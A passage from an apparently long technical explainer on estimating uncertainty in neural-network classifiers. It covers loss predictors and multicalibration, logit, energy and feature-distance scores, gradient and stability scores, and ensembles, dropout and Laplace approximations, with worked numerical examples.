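expected loss − H(p) = (p* − p) × ln((1 − p)/p) = (p* − p)H′(p)

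H′(p), the slope of H at p, equals the loss if the label is class 1 minus the loss if the label is class 0. Gollakota and colleagues give the same formula for every proper loss, with a different H for each.

Suppose the network outputs p = 0.999 when the true probability p* is 0.3. The self-entropy is 0.008. The gap is the slope, −6.91, times p* − p, −0.699, which is 4.83. The expected loss is therefore 4.84, about 600 times the self-entropy.

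Because of the slope, the same error in p makes the self-entropy a much worse estimate of the expected loss at extreme probabilities. If p is 0.1 too high, the expected loss exceeds the self-entropy by 0.04 at p = 0.6 but by 0.69 at p = 0.999. At p = 0.5 the slope is zero, so the self-entropy equals the expected loss however wrong p is. For example, a network that outputs 0.5 for every input has a loss of 0.69 whatever the labels are. If 90% of the inputs belong to class 1, the network is badly miscalibrated, but no loss predictor can improve on its self-entropy.

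### Multicalibration

Suppose a network gives every scan a 0.9 probability of being healthy. Half the scans come from each of two hospitals:

| Scans | Share healthy | Self-entropy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 98% | 0.325 | 0.149 |
| Hospital B | 82% | 0.325 | 0.501 |
| All | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The network is calibrated overall, but not within either hospital. A loss predictor that can distinguish the hospitals can forecast a loss of 0.149 for hospital A and 0.501 for hospital B. But the network could use the same information to improve its own predictions. If it output 0.98 for hospital A and 0.82 for hospital B, its test loss would fall from 0.325 to 0.285, and its self-entropy would match the expected loss in both hospitals.

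A network is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated on every group in some large collection, and not just on average. The formal definition uses weight functions c, with values between −1 and 1, that can depend on the input and the prediction. With y equal to 1 for class 1 and 0 otherwise, the multicalibration error is

the largest |average of (y − p) × c| over all the functions c in the collection

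In the example, setting c to +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B gives an error of 0.08. A larger collection makes the requirement stricter. If c can depend only on the prediction p, the definition reduces to ordinary calibration.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that a loss predictor can beat the self-entropy only if the network has a multicalibration error. The main step is short. On an example with label y, the actual loss minus the self-entropy is (y − p)H′(p). Suppose a loss predictor adds a correction δ to the self-entropy. Its advantage, meaning the reduction in average squared error, is

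2 × average of δ(y − p)H′(p) − average of δ²

The second average is never negative, so the advantage can be positive only if the first average is. But then δH′(p) is a weight function on which the network is miscalibrated. In other words, the correction itself shows where the network's probabilities are wrong. For suitably matched collections of loss predictors and weight functions, the full theorem gives limits in both directions:

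½ × best advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage)

The upper bound allows a slightly larger set of loss predictors, which can mix their forecasts with the self-entropy. The weight functions include the factor H′(p), so miscalibration near p = 0.5 contributes little. The theorem applies to binary classification with losses between 0 and 1, and applying it to the log loss requires keeping the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

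The result implies that a head attached to a classifier either does little better than the self-entropy or reveals an error in the classifier that the developers could correct. This may explain why the gains on CIFAR-10 were so small for both ConfidNet and Yoo and Kweon's head, although those experiments had ten classes and measured success differently. A head can still be useful during training, when it may reveal such errors, and on tasks where the model has no self-entropy.

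### Experiments on tabular data

To test the connection, Gollakota and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on two tabular datasets, one about credit default and one about bank marketing. They added four kinds of loss predictor, which used the input and the classifier's prediction to predict the squared loss rather than the log loss. They measured calibration on 13 groups of people in one dataset and 15 in the other, defined by combinations of features such as occupation, education and gender.

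Loss predictors had a larger advantage for classifiers with a higher maximum calibration error across groups. The advantage was also larger on worse-calibrated groups for naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, which were poorly calibrated. It was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, even within single groups. These results support the theory, but a correlation on two tabular datasets is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be for an image classifier.

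The experiment also suggests an easy way to check a trained classifier for miscalibration, given spare labelled data. One trains a loss predictor on part of the data and compares its squared error with that of the self-entropy on the rest. If the loss predictor's error is clearly lower, the classifier is miscalibrated on some group of inputs, which one can look for among those where the two forecasts differ most.

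### When outside information helps

A loss predictor can do much better if it has information the classifier lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere. The hospital may be unable to retrain the classifier, but it has doctors' observations and patients' histories, which can show that the classifier is unreliable for certain patients. Features from a large pretrained model can also provide useful extra information.

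The wolf classifier that uses only the background shows why the source of a loss predictor's features matters. The classifier's loss is 0.02 on a wolf in the snow and 3.91 on a dog in the snow. If its last layer retains only the background, a loss predictor that uses that layer cannot distinguish the two photographs and predicts a loss of about 0.1 for both. A predictor that uses features from another model could recognise the dog and predict a loss near 3.91, because 2% of the dogs in the training source were in snow, which gave it examples to learn from. The same features would also make a better wolf classifier possible.

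### Inputs unlike the training data

The theorem is about averages over a single distribution. A classifier that is perfectly multicalibrated on that distribution can be arbitrarily wrong on inputs from outside it, and training a loss predictor on data from the distribution doesn't determine its output on those inputs either.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, network A becomes more confident as x moves away from zero. Suppose its probabilities are correct between −1 and 1, where all the training data lie. Its expected loss then falls from 0.69 at x = 0 to 0.37 at x = 1. A loss predictor that extended this trend linearly would forecast −0.95 at x = 5, which is impossible for a log loss. Replacing the negative forecast with zero would imply that the classifier is certain to be right there. If the two classes are in fact equally likely at x = 5, the expected loss there is 5.0. The loss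 predictor would be wrong for the same reason as the classifier, because both extend a trend beyond the training data.

Corbière and colleagues did not test ConfidNet on unfamiliar data, and neither did Yoo and Kweon with their head. Lahlou and colleagues did test DEUP on such data. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar images. They first had to define a loss for images that belong to no class. Their network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and the loss is the sum of the log losses on these predictions. For a house number, the correct answer is "no" for all ten classes. Suppose instead that there are three classes, cat, dog and horse, and that the network's outputs for an image are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The loss is 0.21 if the image shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a bicycle.

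To give the second model some experience of unfamiliar images, they divided the CIFAR-10 classes into groups, trained classifiers without one group at a time, and recorded the losses on the missing classes. The second model also received two extra features, an estimate of how common similar inputs are in the training data and the variance from DUE, an existing uncertainty method. In related experiments, the input alone had not been enough. The table shows how well each method's score ranked images by their actual loss, and how well it detected house numbers:

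| Method | Rank correlation with the loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| Ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

DEUP was the best at ranking losses but only equalled the ensemble at detecting house numbers, and training it took about as much compute as training an ensemble of five networks. DEUP used DUE for one of its inputs, so the fairest comparison is with DUE, which it beat by 0.048 in rank correlation and 0.004 in AUROC. The researchers ignored irreducible loss in this test, so they used the predicted loss itself as the score.

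### Learned confidence branches

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed a branch that needs neither unfamiliar images nor recorded losses. It outputs a number c between 0 and 1. During training, the probabilities p are mixed with the correct answer, and a penalty discourages low values of c:

mixed probabilities = c × p + (1 − c) × correct answer

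total loss = log loss of the mixed probabilities − λ ln c

DeVries and Taylor compare this to an exam in which a student can get hints for a penalty. Suppose λ = 1. If the true-class probability is 0.9, the total loss is 0.11 with c at 1, and any hint increases it. If the probability is 0.1, the total loss is 2.30 with c at 1, and lowering c to 0.56 reduces it to 1.28. In general, a hint reduces the total loss only if the true-class probability is below 1/(1 + λ). The branch doesn't receive the label, so it has to learn which inputs tend to have a low true-class probability, much as ConfidNet does.

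The method needed several adjustments. With a fixed λ, c often drifted to 1 for every input, so DeVries and Taylor change λ during training to keep the average penalty near a fixed budget. They give hints on only half of the examples, because otherwise the network can rely on the hints instead of learning difficult cases. They also distort the training images heavily so that the network still makes some mistakes on them.

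They tested how well three networks trained on CIFAR-10 could distinguish its images from a mixture of photographs of other objects and scenes. Replacing confidence with c raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.953, from 0.929 to 0.957 and from 0.939 to 0.971. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the last network accepted 42% of the unfamiliar images using confidence and 19% using c. In another comparison that used some unfamiliar images for tuning, the branch beat ODIN, a score computed from an ordinary classifier, in five of six cases.

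The branch was not trained on any unfamiliar images, so it probably reacts to features that also occur in difficult familiar images. Consistent with this, a threshold chosen to separate correct from incorrect CIFAR-10 predictions also worked fairly well for detecting unfamiliar images, with an average error of 10.8% instead of 9.1% for the last network. If so, the branch would miss unfamiliar images whose features resemble those of easy familiar ones.

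Both tests under shift used small convolutional networks, and neither examined known classes in new surroundings. DEUP's test also used images of house numbers, which had already proved too easy a test of training with noise. Before relying on a loss predictor in a new setting, a user should therefore compare its predictions with the actual losses on some labelled examples from that setting.

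## Scoring an input with one trained network

Unlike a loss predictor, many scores need no further training because they use the trained classifier's logits, its internal features, or the way its output responds to a small change.

### Maximum logit and energy

Because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, a photograph with the logits 8, 1 and 0 gets exactly the same probabilities as one with 18, 11 and 10. Two simple scores keep the overall level, which the softmax discards:

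maximum logit = the largest of z₁, …, z_K

energy = −T ln(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

Here T is a temperature, usually 1. A low maximum logit or a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input.

| Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.9988 | 8 | −8.001 |
| 18, 11, 10 | 0.9988 | 18 | −18.001 |

The energies differ by 10, as do the maximum logits. At T = 1, the energy equals ln(confidence) minus the maximum logit. Apart from the sign, the two scores are therefore nearly equal when the network is confident, and they never differ by more than ln K. Both come from the forward pass that produces the prediction, so they take almost no extra computation.

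Logits are also less affected by rounding than confidence is. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) notes that confidence is sometimes exactly 1.0 for part of the training data and part of the unfamiliar data. With two classes and 32-bit arithmetic, confidence rounds to 1.0 when one logit exceeds the other by about 17. Confidence cannot rank such inputs, but their logits still differ.

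*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a house number, but the energies were −11.2 and −7.1. In tests on six unfamiliar datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, an average of 51% of the unfamiliar images passed the confidence threshold and 33% passed the energy threshold.

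The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919. AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.910 on house numbers and from 0.885 to 0.852 on photographs of textures. At the chosen threshold, the energy score still accepted fewer house numbers (36% instead of 48%).

### Many similar classes

The maximum logit helps most when a network has many similar classes. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and gives a familiar dog a logit of 12 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for every other class. An unfamiliar object gets a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the rest.

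| Image | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog, two possible breeds | 0.50 | 12 | −12.7 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.75 | 8 | −8.3 |

Confidence ranks the unfamiliar object as safer, while the other scores rank the two correctly. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit for this reason. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, replacing confidence with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC only from 0.901 to 0.902. For a network trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, it rose from 0.76 to 0.86.

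Much of the gain on Places365 came from textures and artificial blobs. On photographs of other kinds of scenes, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. For a network trained on ImageNet, the maximum logit was worse than confidence at detecting noise with extreme pixel values (0.79 against 0.89).

The maximum logit and the energy are also poor at finding mistakes. They make the prediction for the dog look safe, even though the network has about an even chance of naming the wrong breed, as its confidence of 0.50 indicates. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how well several scores detected wrong predictions by convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and given a new last layer. The AUROC was 0.88 for confidence, 0.80 for the maximum logit and 0.78 for energy. They attribute energy's lower AUROC to the new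 last layers, whose training left the scale of the logits uncalibrated.

### Why the level is hard to interpret

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of the training data. A high energy would then mark a rare input. But the log loss on an example is ln Σ exp(zₖ) minus the logit of the correct class, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. A network could add 100 to all its logits for every bicycle without changing its test loss, but its energy would then be lower for bicycles than for cats. The log loss therefore does not by itself make energy a measure of density.

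Training does limit how much the overall level of the logits can vary. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the logits is pₖ for each wrong class and pₖ − 1 for the correct one, and these sum to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the class weight vectors in the last layer, and weight decay shrinks it, so the average logit stays close to a constant that hardly depends on the input.

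This fits an observation in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that familiar and unfamiliar inputs often have similar average logits, but unfamiliar ones have a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. So in practice, the maximum logit mostly measures how far the top class is above the average. The paper proposes LogitGap, which directly measures the average gap between the largest logit and the others. It is 7.5 for both sets of logits in the first table because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the gaps.

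If there are two classes and the average logit is the same for every input, the maximum logit, the energy and the confidence rank inputs identically. Logit scores can therefore add information beyond confidence mainly when there are more than two classes.

Some classes also have higher logits than others on every image. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) subtracts each class's average logit, measured on familiar validation images, before computing the energy. This removes differences between classes but not an offset that varies from one input to the next. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes NODE-SAFE, which restrains such variation but does so during training.

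Logit scores can fail far from the training data in the same way as confidence. Suppose the one-dimensional network A has logits x and −x. Its energy is −1.13 at x = 1, the edge of its training data, and −5.00 at x = 5, so the distant input scores as more familiar.

### Distance to the training data

The last layer discards most of the information it receives. An 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 typically computes 512 features and turns them into ten logits. At least 502 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on any logit, so an input can be highly unusual in those directions without this affecting the network's confidence or energy score. A distance measured on the features can detect such inputs.

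The Mahalanobis score, which Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, treats each class as a cluster. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, describes the usual steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and save the features f from the layer before the logits.
2. Average the features of each class to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Compute how the features vary around their class means, pooling all classes into one covariance matrix S.
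4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class mean, and take the smallest:

distance to class c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The matrix S⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 around a class mean. An input that differs from the mean by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while the same difference in only the second gives a squared distance of 16.

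The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th nearest training example. It makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. With k = 1, a single odd training image could make an odd input look familiar, and a larger k reduces this risk.

Both scores need one pass over the training data in advance. After that, the Mahalanobis score needs only the class means and one matrix, which is fewer than 300,000 numbers for a ten-class network with 512 features. The nearest-neighbour score needs the features of every training image. For the 45,000 images Ray used, that is 23 million numbers, which the user must search for every new input.

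### Deep k-nearest neighbours

An early experiment with neighbours used their labels instead of their distance. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, describe a method called deep k-nearest neighbours, which works in four steps:

1. Find the k training examples nearest to the input in each layer of the network.
2. For each possible class, count the neighbours with a different label.
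3. Compare this count with the counts for a separate set of labelled examples. The share of those examples with a higher count is the score of the class.
4. Predict the class with the highest score. That score is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network has three layers, and the search finds ten neighbours in each. If 27 of the 30 neighbours are sevens, the count for "seven" is 3, the number of neighbours with other labels. If 40% of the separate examples have a count above 3, the credibility is 0.40.

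A network trained on handwritten digits had medium to high confidence on many letters from printed fonts, but all of the letters had low credibility. The results were similar for a network trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. But the method measures only how much the neighbours agree, not how far away they are. An input very far from its nearest neighbours can therefore have high credibility if they happen to share a label.

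### Later results on feature distances

Later work found that the Mahalanobis score depends heavily on how the user prepares the features. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) used the score to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. The plain version had an AUROC of 0.85. Combining distances from several layers and slightly altering the input raised this to 0.97, but these additions have settings that need careful tuning.

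Ray tested the plain score on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers, unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and noise as the unfamiliar data. The plain score's average AUROC was only 0.68, compared with 0.90 for the nearest-neighbour score on the same network. In Ray's early experiments, a single direction accounted for 55% of the variation in the features. This makes the covariance matrix hard to invert accurately, which may explain the low AUROC. Ray's remedy is to scale every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances.

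### Feature collapse

Measuring distances works only if unfamiliar inputs have unusual features. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* points out that a neural network can map different inputs to the same features. Researchers call it feature collapse when an unfamiliar input gets the same features as a familiar one.

Ordinary training can give an unfamiliar input the same features as a training input, because the log loss does not reward keeping information that does not help separate the training classes. If the wolf classifier's last features record only the background, a sledge in the snow has the same logits, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours as a wolf in the snow. Pearce and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritise this overlap.

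Some training methods deliberately compress the features. CenterLoss adds a penalty on the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class, which makes each cluster tighter. Ray compared networks trained with and without it, keeping the rest of the detector the same. The detector measured the Mahalanobis distance on features from a middle and a late layer, and a small network combined this distance with the self-entropy and the similarity to the nearest class mean.

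| | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| AUROC, unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| AUROC, noise | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average AUROC | 0.937 | 0.948 |

CenterLoss raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy improved slightly, but detection got worse. Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room between classes for unfamiliar inputs to stand out, or that they make the covariance matrix harder to invert, but did not test these explanations separately.

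The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. The table compares one training run with CenterLoss and one without, and their average AUROCs differ by 0.012. When Ray repeated the training with CenterLoss using five random seeds, the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. Ray did not repeat the training without CenterLoss, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

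The small network that produced the final score had also trained on noise and on other house numbers. The house numbers probably mattered little, because leaving them out of training changed the average AUROC only from 0.937 to 0.938. Using only the late layer lowered the average to 0.927, a small difference but consistent with the idea that earlier layers contain information that later ones lose.

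### Gradients with an assumed label

During training, the gradient of the loss shows how the weights should change to fit an example better. A new input has no label, but a user can assume one and compute the gradient without updating the network.

GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2021, assumes that all classes are equally likely. The loss is then −(1/K) Σ ln pₖ, and its gradient with respect to logit k is pₖ − 1/K. For the last-layer weight that connects feature fⱼ to class k, the gradient is (pₖ − 1/K)fⱼ. Adding up the absolute values over all these weights gives a simple product:

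score = Σ |pₖ − 1/K| × Σ |fⱼ|

A high score suggests a familiar input. For the cat photograph, the first factor is 1.331, just below its maximum of 1.333 for three classes. If the absolute values of the features sum to 20, the score is 26.6. An input with the same probabilities but a sum of 5 would score only 6.7.

GradNorm depends only on the probabilities and the features, so it can separate two inputs with equal confidence if their features differ in size. It cannot detect feature collapse, and it would also score an unfamiliar input as familiar if that input had strong features and high confidence. The last-layer version adds almost no computation because its formula needs no backward pass.

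Lee and AlRegib use the whole network and a label that marks every class as present at once, which never happens in training. They measure the size of the gradient for each set of weights, which requires both a forward and a backward pass. They reason that a network would have to adjust only its last connections to fit this label to a familiar input, but would also have to learn new features for an unfamiliar one.

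In the first test, a network trained on handwritten digits had much smaller gradients on other digits than on four datasets of colour images, but the losses computed with the same kind of label overlapped across the datasets. The loss is a single number, while the gradients give one number for every set of weights, so they can preserve differences that don't appear in the loss.

Here a large gradient suggests an unfamiliar input, but in GradNorm it suggests a familiar one. How to interpret a gradient's size therefore depends on the assumed label, the loss and the layers.

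In their main experiments, Lee and AlRegib reported an AUROC of 0.998 for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, compared with 0.883 for confidence. But they passed the gradient sizes to a small detector that had trained on other images from the same two datasets. The result shows that gradients can identify a kind of unfamiliar image that the detector has trained on, but it is weaker evidence that they can identify images from a source nobody anticipated. The method was also weak on subtle changes to a dataset of traffic signs. It detected the mildest noise with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and the strongest with 0.95.

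### Small changes to the input

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, uses a gradient to alter an image slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence. It then runs the altered image through the network, divides the logits by a temperature such as 1,000 and uses the new confidence as the score. The method relies on the change raising confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

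When Lee and AlRegib repeated the ODIN method on a CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.883 to 0.949. With the datasets reversed, the AUROC was 0.815 with or without ODIN.

Other scores measure how stable a prediction is. The user alters the input slightly in ways that should not affect the label, such as a slight blur, and checks whether the prediction changes. Gursoy and Mansard caution that mirroring or cropping is usually safe for natural images but not for digits, text or classes that depend on orientation. For example, mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d".

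One suggested way to estimate stability is to divide the top class's lead over its rivals by the size of the lead's gradient. This gives a rough distance to the point where the lead vanishes, which depends on both how large the lead is and how quickly it can shrink. A lead of 4 gives a distance of 2 if the gradient has a size of 2, but only 0.5 if it has a size of 8. The estimate assumes that the lead changes linearly, and its value depends on which layer's features the user chooses.

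### When stability adds to confidence

Kalita and Singh study a consistency score, a typical measure of stability. They apply six mild changes to each image: rotation by 2 degrees, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. The score is the average of two numbers, the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six changes leave the class the same and confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.89.

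They first prove that a changed prediction says something about the original logits. Let the margin be the gap between the two largest logits, and let Δ be the vector of changes in the logits. For another class to overtake the predicted one, the fall in the predicted class's logit plus the rise in the other's must be at least as large as the margin. The sum of two such changes is at most √2 times the length of Δ. So the prediction can change only if

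margin ≤ √2 × length of Δ

For logits of 8, 1 and 0, the margin is 7, so Δ must have a length of at least 4.95 to produce a tie. The shortest such change lowers the cat logit by 3.5 and raises the dog logit by 3.5.

The margin is already known from the original image, so stability can add information only if, among images with the same logits, wrong predictions tend to move by a different amount from right ones. Kalita and Singh tested this by grouping images by margin. Within the groups, the size of the movement identified mistakes with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

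| Task | Confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, pretrained networks with a new last layer | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Mistakes, networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| House numbers among CIFAR-10 images | 0.890 | 0.841 |
| CIFAR-100 among CIFAR-10 images | 0.853 | 0.844 |
| Attacked images among clean ones | 0.370 | 0.829 |

In the first four rows, the consistency score was worse than confidence, although it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Averaging the predictions over altered copies worked better than measuring how much they disagreed. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the confidence of the averaged prediction detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.939.

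In the last row, an attacker changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range to cause a wrong prediction. Such attacks make the network very confident in the wrong class, so the original logits are misleading, but mildly altering the attacked input often changes the prediction. An attacker who knows about this check can evade it by also making the wrong prediction stable under such alterations, but fewer attacks then succeed. When the attacker strongly prioritized stability, with a limit of 4/255, the AUROC of the consistency score fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the network's original prediction, compared with 98% without that priority.

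Stability also helped on noisy images, where confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points on average. The consistency score's AUROC for detecting mistakes there was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most useful change, probably because it removes some of the noise that caused the mistake. On images that were already blurred, the score's AUROC was about 0.04 lower than the margin's.

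Kalita and Singh combined stability with confidence. This raised the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when they fitted the combination to labelled images with the same noise, but by 0.009 when they fitted it to clean images. To get the larger gain, a user would therefore need to know what kind of disturbance to expect and have labelled examples of it.

A prediction can also be stable and wrong. On retinal scans, one network was right only 63% of the time but kept its prediction under 91% of the changes. This was partly because some diseases were much rarer in the training data than in the test data, so the network seldom predicted them.

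The margin inequality can also be used to certify new images with only one forward pass each. Kalita and Singh measure how far the logits move on a set of unlabelled images and derive a threshold for the margin. A new image is certified if its margin exceeds this threshold. If the new images come from the same source as the unlabelled set, the probability that an image is certified and any of the six changes alters its prediction is at most a chosen level. At a level of 5%, the method certified 23% of images, and the predictions were right for 98.9% of these, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The guarantee does not extend to data from another source. The method certified fewer than 1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, although none of the predictions on those certified images changed.

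## Measuring disagreement among models that fit equally well

Two networks with the same test loss may give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. A score from one network cannot show what the other would have predicted, but a user who has several such networks can measure how much their answers differ.

### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model. Each infectious person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if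 β = 1.2 and D = 1. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts about 1.5%.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. One of their tests was ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation across copies:

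| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies are almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varies over 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images is also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

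Individual predictions differ more than the accuracies do. On average, two ResNet-50 copies chose different classes for 16% of the ImageNet images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. Little of the gap between the datasets comes from ObjectNet covering only 113 of the ImageNet classes, because the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25% of the ImageNet images from those classes.

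Calibration can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the fine-tuning. Two that they compared in detail had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A hospital using the fifth camera type could not have used the original test set to decide which of the two to trust.

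### Ensembles and mutual information

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, use this variation to estimate uncertainty:

1. Train several copies of a network on the same data, each with different random initial weights and a different order of training examples.
2. Run the new input through every copy, or member, and average their probabilities.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty.
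4. Compute the entropy of each member's own prediction, and average these entropies.
5. Subtract the second result from the first:

mutual information = entropy of the average − average of the entropies

Suppose one ensemble member, picked at random, is right about the class probabilities. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains mutual information as how much learning which member is right is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label. It is zero if all members give the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. Researchers usually treat it as the epistemic part of the uncertainty and the members' average entropy as the aleatoric part.

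Here are three inputs for an ensemble of four members and two classes:

| Probability of class 1 from each member | Average | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both of the first two inputs, so its confidence and entropy cannot distinguish them, but mutual information can. It suggests that the first input is ambiguous, because every member predicts that both classes are equally likely, and that the second is unfamiliar, because the members confidently predict different classes where the data did not determine the answer. An ensemble can therefore make the joint predictions that an ordinary network cannot.

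The mutual information is zero for the third input, which may be an easy photograph that every member classifies correctly. It would also be zero for a photograph of a dog in the snow if all four members had learned to tell wolves from dogs by the background. Varying the random seed reveals only the mistakes that depend on the seed.

Averaging also improves the predictions. Because log loss is convex, the ensemble's loss on an example is never higher than the average loss of its members. On the second input, whichever label is correct, the members' average loss is 2.31 and the ensemble's loss is 0.69. However, an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

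### Dropout at test time

In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed a substitute that takes less compute because it needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but a user can leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and treat each run as a member of an ensemble. The formula for mutual information stays the same.

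The runs share one set of trained weights, so they tend to vary less than separately trained networks. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, suggest this is why dropout and ensembles gave different patterns of uncertainty in their plots. Switching off a larger share of units also usually increases disagreement everywhere, including on familiar inputs, even though the user has learned nothing new about the data.

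### A Laplace approximation for the last layer

Even with all other layers fixed, many sets of last-layer weights may fit the training data about equally well. A Laplace approximation describes this range with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The curvature of the training loss, including weight decay, determines the distribution's spread. The variance is small for a weight that the data determine well, because changing it raises the loss steeply, and large for a weight that can change with little effect on the loss.

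For two classes, the calculation is short. Write φ for the input's final features, μ for the trained weights of the last layer and Σ for their covariance matrix:

1. Compute the usual gap between the two logits, m = μᵀφ.
2. Compute the variance of this gap, v = φᵀΣφ.
3. Shrink the gap to m / √(1 + πv/8), and convert it to a probability as usual.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that this prevents the confidence of a ReLU network from approaching 1 far from the data. As an input moves away along a ray, the gap m grows in proportion to the features, but so does √v. Their ratio levels off, and the shrunken gap can never exceed

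‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The same idea applies to the one-dimensional network A, whose logit gap is 2x. Its only weight is 2, and the columns show its confidence for different standard deviations of that weight:

| x | Original network | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.954 | 0.829 |
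| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.831 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.831 |

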